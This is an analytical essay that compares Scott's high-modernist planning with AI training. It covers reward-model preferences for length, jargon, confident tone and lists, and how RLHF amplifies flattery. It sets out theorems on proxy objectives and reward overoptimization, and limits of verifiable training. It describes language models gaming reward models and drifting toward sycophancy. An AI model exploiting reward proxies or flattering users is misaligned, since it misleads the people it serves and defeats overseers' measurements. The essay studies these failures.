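If the test showed a leaning, researchers could look for its source by giving the same test to the base model and to versions saved after each later stage of training. A leaning in the base model would have come from the text that model was trained on. One that appeared only after training on the developer's example answers would probably have come from those answers, and the developer could try to correct it with a more balanced set.

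## Do models have a taste for visible order?

A model might show no preference between settlements designed by experts and those designed by villagers, yet still prefer settlements with straighter streets. That would be a taste for visible order, and the claim that machine learning systems are free of high-modernist ideology depends partly on their lacking it.

### Villages in straight lines

Tanzania's resettlement campaign shows how much harm such a taste can do. In December 1973 Nyerere made living in villages compulsory. As Scott describes it, officials had a clear picture of a proper village, with houses close together in straight lines along a road and fields in large blocks, each growing a single crop. Rural Tanzanians lived in almost the opposite way, in small, scattered settlements away from the main roads, and grew several crops together. In a trial in the Dodoma region in 1970,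 teams had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign stretched the teams further.

About 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, so people had to walk a long way to usable plots. From 1973 to 1975 the country had to import huge amounts of food. Nyerere said the money spent on it would have bought every family a cow. Scott argues that the planners held to "a certain aesthetic" like a religious faith, and that contrary evidence hardly affected it. The farmers, who had been adapting their crops and settlements to the climate and the market for two decades, were much better empiricists. The planners' aesthetic also flattered the officials, as high modernism usually did.

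Officials had a practical motive as well as taste, since they could easily reach and watch a village beside a main road. But in Ethiopia's later and more brutal campaign, one farmer had to move a large, well-built house some twenty feet to line it up with the rest of its row. Moving it can hardly have made the farmer easier to watch. Officials seem more likely to have required it out of taste, or because they were following a template shaped by somebody else's taste.

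The writer and activist Jane Jacobs argued in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961) that it is a mistake to judge how well a place works by how tidy it looks. Residents of a housing project in East Harlem despised its neat rectangular lawn, because they lived among strangers and had nowhere to buy a newspaper or a cup of coffee. On Jacobs's own street in Manhattan, the owner of a delicatessen kept a drawer for neighbours' keys, a service that no planner would have thought to include in a plan. She pointed out that the inside of an aeroplane engine also looks chaotic to anyone who doesn't understand it.

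Under her distinction, a preference for straight streets counts as a taste for visible order only if it persists when straight streets work no better than others.

### Lists, length and jargon

The page layout of a language model's answer is the closest thing it has to a street plan. Headings and bullet points can help a reader, but they can also make unconnected remarks look like an argument. Researchers have looked for a preference for this formatting in reward models, which score answers during training, and in model judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people.

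Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues came close to running Jacobs's test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. GPT-4o then rewrote each altered answer to remove the added feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Four reward models and three model judges chose between the versions, using 100 questions for each feature. Three people also judged every pair, and their majority vote determined the human choice.

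The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did. But they chose the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They also chose vague answers much more often than people did. The model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

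In this study, reward models scored answers that look thorough and expert above plainer ones that people found better. The study doesn't support the common complaint that reward models favour lists more than people do.

Model judges may be worse than reward models in this respect. In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo compared answers that differed only in their formatting. It preferred the version with a list about 76 percent of the time and the one with bold text 89.5 percent of the time. In larger collections of real comparisons, both people and GPT-4 favoured lists, bold text and longer answers, but GPT-4 usually did so more strongly. Sometimes it chose the answer with worse content because the formatting was better. However, two of the seven models in the study were indifferent to lists.

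Reward models also tend to favor answers that sound certain. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models wrong answers in two versions, one stated flatly and one that began by admitting doubt. All five tended to score the flat version higher, although the version that admitted doubt would be safer for a reader.

### From a lean to a habit

These preferences probably start with fairly mild preferences among the people who rate answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their reward models. When only one of two answers was structured as a list, people chose the list 65.5 percent of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the preference for longer answers in one well-known set of ratings as consistent but modest.

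Training can amplify a preference of this size. If raters choose the list two times out of three, the reward model learns to score lists somewhat higher. A language model trained to raise that score then does best by writing a list every time.

The usual formulas show how large the effect could be. A reward model fitted to a 65.5 percent preference would score the list higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. Developers normally balance the score against a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training that runs to its optimum gives

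new odds of a list = old odds × e^(0.64 / β)

With β at 0.1, which Zhang and colleagues used in one experiment, the odds rise about 600-fold. A model that used lists half the time would end up using them more than 99 percent of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same mechanism for flattery. They show that training initially pushes a model towards agreeing with its users if answers that agree score higher on average than those that don't. This reasoning isn't specific to flattery, so it should hold for lists too.

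Zhang and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They first removed every answer containing a list from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. This model was almost indifferent to lists, preferring them 51 percent of the time. Then they added comparisons in which the answer with a list always won. An addition of 0.7 percent raised the preference to 77.5 percent. Language models trained with biased reward models went on to use more lists and bold text. The increase was largest when the reward model kept scoring new answers throughout training, because adding a list is much easier than improving the content of an answer.

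Developers can also reverse such a habit. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model preferred the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern for dashes. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 dashes per thousand words before Meta's later training and none after it, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62.

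A company can change its model's taste in the next round of training, whereas in Tanzania failed harvests barely changed the officials' idea of a good village. But the newer reward models in the mathematics test still scored answers partly by appearance, favoring short answers instead of long ones.

### Answers that look alike

High modernists wanted villages to be uniform as well as neat. Ethiopia's planners set a target of 1,000 inhabitants for every village and 1,000 square metres for every compound, so that they could use one drawing for the whole country. If language models tend to give everyone the same answer, they might produce similar uniformity without anyone ordering it.

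In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

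Those figures are less striking than they appear. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be much more alike than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that it was typically 0.70 to 0.72. Answers in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so some convergence remained.

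Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. Nobody has properly measured how often people would mention a river, and the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one measure of variety, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance.

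Giving similar answers isn't the same as having a taste for order, because a repeated answer need not be an orderly one. Sameness would matter more in planning. If fifty towns asked for ways to revive a high street and most got the same three suggestions, the towns could end up more alike even if none of the suggestions called for an orderly layout.

### Streets and cities

Researchers don't appear to have asked models for an ideal city, village or farm and then measured how regular the results were. The closest research is on how models describe real or hypothetical cities.

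For *GenAI Models Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o invent data about cities and compared it with real data. In one exercise, the model produced density profiles, which list how densely land is built up at increasing distances from a city's centre. In real cities, density falls overall but often rises again for a stretch, perhaps at an old suburb or beyond a park. The typical real profile had 19 such reversals, while the typical invented one had none. More detailed instructions produced a few reversals, but most invented profiles still had none.

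The invented cities are neater than real ones. However, GPT-4o was estimating what cities are like, not what they should be like, and a person estimating the same figures would probably smooth them too. The result is better evidence of simplification than of taste. A planner who relied on such data would still miss the exceptions found in real cities.

Another exercise concerned two of Jacobs's recommendations, short blocks and buildings of varied age. In GPT-4o's invented neighbourhoods, short blocks went with more pedestrians, as she would have expected, but at 52 sites in Melbourne they went with fewer. Older buildings went with more pedestrians in Melbourne and slightly fewer in the invented data. GPT-4o seems to have learned part of Jacobs's doctrine and applied it as a general rule, whereas she would have gone out and watched the street. Le Corbusier also relied too heavily on general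 rules, though his taste in cities was different.

Image generators provide some evidence that models don't favour a single layout. *Generative AI for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a system that produces satellite-style pictures of neighbourhoods. When only the city's name changed in the instructions for housing and parkland, the system put one large park in the middle of a Chicago neighbourhood, scattered the greenery around houses in Dallas and spread it along the streets in Los Angeles. It appears to reproduce each city's usual layout, good or bad, instead of correcting it.

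Models may also have a standard for how a street ought to look. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, showed three models 3,000 street scenes from around the world. The models described each scene first without an assigned viewpoint and then from the viewpoints of seven world regions. Their default descriptions were closest to those they gave as Europeans or North Americans, at an average distance of 0.134, compared with 0.174 for the other regions. Changing the viewpoint most affected the models' scores for wealth and safety.

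The models impersonated the regional viewpoints themselves, so the distances may partly reflect stereotypes. The study also didn't separate regular streets from irregular ones. A preference for European streets would not show a preference for grids, because some European cities, such as Venice, have irregular streets.

### A taste nobody chose

Horning argues that automated systems can have an aesthetic without a planner. Nobody at a social media company needs to decide what its users' pictures should look like. The feed promotes whatever has held attention and served the company's commercial aims, people who want an audience imitate it, and a common style emerges. Horning's example is the minimalist look that Instagram favoured for years. Horning thinks generated images work similarly, because they default to the conventional rendering of whatever the user asks for.

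The research on reward models supports the first part of this argument quite well. Raters mildly preferred lists, and training magnified that preference without anyone having to want the result. But it is only partly true that nobody chose it, because a company that knows about a habit and can remove it is also making a choice when it leaves it in place. *The Last Fingerprint* mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, acknowledged adjusting how often ChatGPT used dashes after users expressed a preference.

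Horning goes further and claims that generated images express the idea of order behind AI's authoritarian tendencies, or what those in power believe "looks right". This is much harder to accept. Most generated pictures aren't plans for anything, unlike Le Corbusier's drawings, which proposed where people should live. A café owner who paints the walls white to attract Instagram users has given in to a fashion, but can repaint them next year. The Tanzanian villagers could not choose the layout of their villages, and police burned or pulled down the houses of some who refused to move.

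### From the page to the street

A taste for neat prose or pictures becomes high-modernist only when it guides how people's lives are rearranged. Some evidence suggests that models' tastes could influence the people who make such decisions. *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations* (2025) calls image generators common tools for depicting planning alternatives, and warns that official pictures of a project affect whether people see it as safe, desirable and legitimate. *The urban right to AI* (2026) says such systems increasingly influence how planners picture and present a city's future. If a generator makes every proposed square clean, sunny and uncluttered, the existing market will look worse by comparison than it should.

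There seems to be no documented case in which a model's preference for tidiness led to a decision that moved people or rebuilt their district. Proving one would be difficult because officials who clear a market usually have other reasons, such as rents or traffic. Investigators would need to show that the officials preferred the plan for its appearance, that the model produced that appearance, and that a messier picture of the same plan would have been less likely to win approval.

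The better-established biases, in favour of length and vagueness, could do harm less visibly. Suppose a council receives 3,000 submissions about a redevelopment and uses a model judge to pick the strongest. The developer's consultants have sent forty pages with headings and general assurances about vibrancy. A stallholder has sent half a page explaining that the delivery vans need the side street before seven in the morning. The stallholder's letter contains the kind of local knowledge that Scott's planners ignored, and the judge might well rank it lower for being short and specific. The council could check for this by rewriting the letter in the consultants' style, without adding facts, and seeing whether its rank improved.

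## Does training favour what can be counted?

If a model judge ranks a stallholder's useful letter below forty less useful pages from consultants, it is scoring something easier to detect than usefulness. James C. Scott expected the same weakness in planners, who prefer a single value to maximise. Training needs one, because the algorithm that adjusts a model's billions of weights must have one number to raise or lower. Developers can combine several goals in that number, but a goal that nobody has measured or judged can't affect it.

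### What happens to the goals left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically what happens to goals that an objective omits. They imagine a person who cares about several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. The person relies on a robot, the paper's term for any AI system, whose proxy objective covers only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum, and the robot keeps raising its score as long as it can.

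"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. Suppose a robot managing a forest is scored only on timber, and it stops while some fodder is left. It could score higher by replacing a little of the fodder with timber, so this can't be the final state. The robot will remove the fodder even if its score doesn't penalise fodder.

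Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising, and add that the final state may not be bad. Someone who cared very little about fodder might be happy with a forest that was all timber. It is harder to say when pursuing a proxy must do harm.

Suppose a forest has 12 units of growing capacity, divided among timber (*t*), fodder (*f*) and game (*g*), so that *t* + *f* + *g* = 12. Its true value to everyone who uses it is √*t* + √*f* + √*g*, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. An official rewards the forester only for timber, and the remaining capacity goes equally to fodder and game.

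| Timber | Fodder and game, each | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.16 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.46 |

The official sees steady progress all the way down the table. The true value rises until there are four units of timber, then falls, and is back where it started at about 7.8. The last two units of timber reduce the value by about twice as much as the six before them. An official who checked the early results against the villagers' opinions would have found everybody better off, much as the first generation of planted spruce seemed to prove the German foresters right.

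This result depends on several assumptions, including that capacity is fixed, so timber can grow only at the expense of something else, and that returns diminish. If the true value were simply *t* + *f* + *g*, it would be 12 for every division of the forest, and the official's proxy would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture both conditions in what they call sensitivity, the value a person gains when a little more of the limited resource goes to one attribute. In the forest, the sensitivity of timber is 1 / (2√*t*). With one unit of timber it is 0.5, compared with about 0.21 for fodder and game, so growing a little more timber raises total value. With ten units it is 0.16, compared with 0.5 for the other two, so growing more timber lowers it.

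The result also depends on the forester pursuing the proxy to the end, with nothing protecting the other uses. If village law reserved three units each for fodder and game, timber would stop at six units and the true value would be 5.91, higher than at the start. The starting point matters too, because in a forest that was already balanced, even the first extra unit of timber would do harm. The equal split between fodder and game affects only the intermediate stages, since the forest ends up all timber however the forester divides the remainder.

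In this forest the loss is limited, since fodder and game can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be much greater when an omitted attribute can keep deteriorating. Under their conditions, a robot optimising any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

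Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that recommends videos or articles. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, and the site's value is the sum of the quantities themselves. The best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the other two can fall to zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each counted quantity, for a total of 14.1. They show that value eventually declines whichever pair the designer picks, so adding a second goal to an objective isn't enough to prevent the decline.

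The theorem applies less directly to organisations that waste a lot. A badly run hospital can often shorten its waiting list without neglecting anything else, because it has slack to use up. Once the slack is gone, every improvement in a measured good has to reduce an unmeasured one. A powerful optimiser will probably use up the slack sooner than a committee would.

The problem also arises with people. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it with the economic theory of how to set incentives for an agent whose actions are hard to observe. Teachers paid by exam results, for example, may stop teaching whatever isn't in the exam. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on AI, who considers it one of the most common patterns for designers to leave something they care about out of the objective.

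### Remedies that need someone who knows

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. But a designer would then have to protect many things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to let the person change the objective as the work proceeds. This achieves nothing in the worst case, because a robot might destroy a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in its score, and the only policy guaranteed to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore rests on the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only as far as its score requires. The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivities, let the robot work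 for a short time and choose again. In the forest, the person should ask for timber until there are four units, then stop because all three sensitivities are equal.

This guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Combining the remedies works better, because the process leads to the best possible state if the person names the most and least sensitive attributes each time and the robot leaves the rest unchanged.

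The mathematics assumes that whoever sets the objective knows how much every attribute matters at each moment. Few of the officials Scott describes knew this. Villagers could have told the Prussian treasury what they used the forest for, but they had no say in its accounts. The guarantee about speed also offers limited reassurance, because a forest changes slowly and evidence of damage can take even longer to appear.

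Other researchers have proposed limiting how strongly a system optimises, a remedy surveyed in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In the example, that would mean stopping at about four units of timber. An official who doesn't know the true value can't tell that four is the right place to stop, though stopping at five or six would do little harm.

### When the score is only slightly wrong

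Training can also go wrong when nobody has deliberately left anything out. A reward model is meant to reflect everything people like about an answer, but it learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much those mistakes matter when a language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score.

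Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on most of these comparisons and used them as proxies. They then raised the proxy's score either through reinforcement learning or through best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers to a request and keeps the one with the highest score.

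With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For best-of-*n*, the true score *R* followed the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, α reflects the early improvement and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Reinforcement learning had a similar formula, with the logarithm of *d* inside the brackets, so the decline was more gradual.

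If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would lower the score to about 0.66. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using a larger language model made surprisingly little difference to where the true score peaked. The usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour had much the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

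Random error cannot fully explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus random noise, picking high scorers would partly mean picking lucky ones. When the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer two points above average on the proxy is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. But a higher proxy score would still always mean a somewhat better answer. Since the true score fell, optimisation had probably produced kinds of answer that the proxy scored much too highly.

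The experiment is a few years old, used small models, and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. But later research found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The answers, as judged by GPT-4, again improved and then got worse, along nearly the same curve. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

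That finding bears on counting because length is about the easiest property of an answer to measure. A model can learn that good answers tend to be long even if it can't learn what makes them good.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. It notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of having more comparisons, which developers would like to know because they pay for each one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers described preferences for padding, jargon and flattery, which suggests that the underlying problem persists. A language model can learn to exploit such preferences without intending to cheat, though people often call this gaming the reward.

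### Answers a computer can check

Developers can do without a reward model when a computer can check the answer. Suppose a language model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25. In one common method, each right attempt then counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below, and training makes the steps of the right attempts more likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the method has no differences to use, so developers look for problems that the model solves some of the time. For programming, they run the model's code against a set of tests.

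Such a checker costs almost nothing to run and takes seconds, so developers can use it millions of times. It also gives the same verdict every time, and flattery doesn't change the result. By contrast, it might take twenty years to see whether a street plan works, and residents would still disagree. This largely explains why mathematics and code advanced first. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in both fields to reinforcement learning and says it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

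Computers had other advantages in these fields, including a huge supply of written solutions to learn from. Law and history also have enormous literatures, but nobody can test a legal opinion by running it, as they can a program.

A checker is a proxy too. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a model could pass them by recognising those cases and returning the expected results. A final answer in mathematics can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. Software that verifies every step of a formal proof leaves much less room for such failures, but it can't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Similarly, a program can pass its tests and still be unpleasant to use.

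The need to check answers also influences which tasks a model practises. Scott explains legibility by comparing old and modern beehives. The combs in a straw hive followed a different pattern in every colony, so taking the honey usually meant driving off the bees, and often destroyed the colony. The modern hive has movable frames and a device that keeps the queen out of the honey chambers, so the beekeeper can inspect the colony and judge its honey by weight. Someone preparing training tasks has a similar reason to rearrange the material so that it is easier to check. A tenancy dispute is hard to mark, but a question about how many days' notice the landlord owed is easy. A model that practises thousands of these easily marked questions will get better at them, and perhaps only slightly better at disputes.

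Legibility in the beehive was good for the bees as well as the beekeeper. Checkable training has similar benefits, because a model trained to produce correct proofs isn't rewarded for confident nonsense that a tired rater might accept. The difficulty is with work that can't be checked this way.

### A growing gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take AI seriously as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they object that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. In the first results of their own project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents produced when attempting open-ended research.

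METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It is known for a chart of the longest tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length had been doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence in November. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

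Figures from real work also show a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that benchmarks suggest models can complete with the length companies report from their own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from another index, and research inside a company differs from a benchmark in many ways besides being harder to check.

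Training that favoured checkable work could explain these findings, but other explanations are possible. Open-ended tasks tend to be longer and often depend on knowledge that nobody gave the model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own results, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Coding should be among the favoured fields, so checkability can't be the whole explanation. A better test would compare tasks that take people equally long and need the same background, but differ in whether a computer can mark them.

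The gap could still matter a great deal to a government. A model might give a ministry excellent forecasts of timber yields but mediocre advice on whether to use the forest for timber. Officials who had learned to trust the forecasts might not notice that the advice was worse.

### Rubrics and thick description

A reader can judge many answers that no computer can check. To use that judgment in training, developers can write a rubric, which lists criteria and the points each is worth. A model grades each answer against the rubric, and the total points become the reward.

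A rubric for a question about clearing a street market might give three points for identifying who would lose a living, two for saying which facts are missing and one for estimating the cost clearly. A confident plan to rebuild everything, with a precise budget but no mention of the stallholders or the missing facts, would score one out of six. So a rubric can reward the habits that high modernists lacked, including asking people what they know. Anthropic does something similar with broader criteria when it trains models to follow written principles.

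A rubric is still an incomplete proxy. A consideration that isn't on the list earns no points, and if training goes far enough, the neglected attributes will suffer, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict. A model might also learn to add a sentence about livelihoods to every answer, even where they aren't relevant. And the model that awards the points may favour vague, lengthy prose, as researchers have found other model judges do. Writing a new rubric for each question would help, as would revising the rubrics when answers start to look formulaic. This is close to the interactive remedy and likewise works only if someone notices what is missing, so the stallholders might write a better rubric than the developer.

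*Meaning Is Not A Metric* argues that better numbers are the wrong goal. It borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin description, which records facts or behaviour without their context, and thick description, which explains what they mean to the people involved. One of its examples is the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the transactions would make the trade look pointless. To learn that the objects signified achievement and social standing, a visitor had to find out how the islanders understood them.

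Institutions have relied on thin descriptions largely because only people could write and interpret thick ones, and no government could afford to hire enough people to do it. A hospital can count readmissions but has trouble recording how an illness has affected someone's family or work. A music service records how many songs a listener skipped, but not whether the listener was working or had friends round. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* proposes that language models can now do part of this interpretive work on a large scale.

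Better metrics may not be enough. After critics complained that social media rewarded clicks and shares, at least one large platform said it would promote "meaningful" interactions instead. People disagreed about whether this worked or merely replaced one superficial measure with another.

This proposal seems to answer part of the problem well. In the theorem's terms, a model that read the villagers' accounts of the forest could have helped the Prussian treasury discover attributes missing from its proxy.

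But institutions often go back to numbers when they have to use a description to make a decision. An official with 3,000 applications for 500 homes needs some way to rank them. If a model turns each applicant's story into a hardship score from 1 to 10, most of the thick description is lost. Applicants would also learn which stories scored well, and advisers would help them write those. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* lists preserving context and more than one interpretation among the remaining challenges. An institution would do better to use the model's reading to decide whom to visit or which rule to change, since those decisions don't need a score.

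### How much of the bias is inherent?

Training changes a model by comparing outputs, so it is unavoidably biased towards what someone can assess. A consideration that never affects a comparison can't influence what that stage of training favours. But people can assess far more than a computer can count. For example, they can prefer one letter to another without being able to put a number on either.

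A single number can also reflect many values. The prediction penalty in pre-training depends on whatever shaped the writing, including grief, sarcasm and local custom, to the extent that people wrote about them. The foresters' revenue figure reflected far fewer things. Scott's remark about few values therefore fits a program trained to predict one cost or raise one city's scores much better than it fits the pre-training of a language model.

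The stronger bias, towards mathematics and code, seems to result mostly from current methods and prices. It should weaken as models get better at judging open-ended work. It probably won't disappear, because running a test will remain cheaper than reading an essay carefully, and companies in a hurry will keep choosing the cheaper signal. Models could therefore improve a good deal at open-ended work and still be worse at it than at mathematics and code.

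Much of the harm in the forest came from the official keeping the measure fixed and pursuing it to the end. Developers and officials can avoid both without any advance in machine learning. Better methods would help most with the remaining difficulty of finding out what the measure omits. If the gap in performance is mainly due to methods, it should start to close once developers put as much effort into judged tasks as into checkable ones. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

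## Is optimisation itself an ideology?

Some critics would reject even a better measure of a forest, because they object to running things by measures at all. They suspect that optimisation, making one quantity as large or as small as possible within given limits, has become an ideology like the planners'. They have different ideologies in mind. Some attack a theory of rationality, others the habits of engineers or the power of large companies, and at least one philosopher worries about plans for the far future of AI.

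### The cheapest diet

Modern optimisation began as a tool for state planners. *The Cult of Optimization*, Phil Tinline's essay in The Ideas Letter, describes how in 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig was planning for the US Air Force with a desk calculator. There were too many possible plans to compare one by one. Commanders said they had considered all the alternatives, which Dantzig thought was garbage, but they relied on experience and "mature judgment". Dantzig's simplex method could find the best plan if somebody stated the goal precisely and both the goal and the limits were simple sums.

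One early problem was to find the cheapest adequate diet. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the amounts of each food and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their prices, the task is to minimise

*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

while making sure that, for every nutrient, the foods together supply at least what a person needs. Kun (2026), in *irrational decision book review*, mentions a team of human "computers" who spent 120 person-days solving a problem of this kind by hand. One solution cost less than $40 a year, according to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans.

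The arithmetic was correct, but the formula left out taste and eating with other people. *Efficiency Is the Enemy* criticises optimisation textbooks for starting with the objective and constraints already in place, without explaining how to get from a real problem to a formula.

### A definition of reason

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht tells the story of the diet in *The Irrational Decision* (2026), a history of how people came to equate rationality with optimisation. Reboot's review calls this way of thinking a "governing ideology". Recht does not object to the mathematics, which he has spent his career on. In Kun's summary of the book, optimisation suits a problem if success is unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the people affected agree that a mathematical answer is good enough, and somebody can write the problem down in the right form.

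Microchips meet these conditions very well. Designers simplified the problem by building chips from standard cells, then had an algorithm search for a good arrangement. The resulting faster chips could run more demanding algorithms. Societies mostly don't meet the conditions. *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, Henry Farrell's review in Programmable Mutter, gives the example of a town that can afford either a playground or a fire station. Parents and business owners want different things, so they have no agreed quantity to maximise, and Recht concludes that "we can't optimize a trade-off".

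Optimisation can rule out any plan that gives a town both a worse playground and slower fire engines than another plan at the same cost. It can also work out how many minutes each extra swing would add to the fire engines' response time, but it can't determine how many minutes a swing is worth to the town.

Recht's more original argument is that the evidence for formulas comes from tests that favour them. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that simple statistical formulas often predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Recht accepts this for cases with clear outcomes, good data and plenty of similar cases to compare. But scoring a contest between a person and a formula requires a clearly defined outcome, which the formula also needs in order to win. In Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, Dan Davies concludes that once there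 is a metric, doing anything other than what the optimiser recommends is suboptimal by definition.

Suppose a council scores street plans by cost and journey time. If an official keeps an awkwardly placed market because the traders look out for elderly customers, the decision will look like a mistake in the council's figures, and further scoring won't change that. Here optimisation resembles an ideology, since it can turn every disagreement into evidence of error.

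One way to avoid this problem is to judge the results without the metric. The council could talk to the customers a year later. Similarly, instead of counting correct answers, researchers sometimes ask experts to read AI-written papers, and the experts have not always judged them favourably.

Kun agrees with much of Recht's argument but thinks it has very little to do with computers. Recht's targets include pandemic school closures, cancer screening and government "nudges", and the reasoning behind them would have been the same if worked out on paper. Kun says the academics who hoped for a computed utopia in the 1960s and 1970s were mostly different people from the economists and businessmen who now talk about rationality to justify what they already wanted. Kun finds no evidence in the book of a direct link between the two groups.

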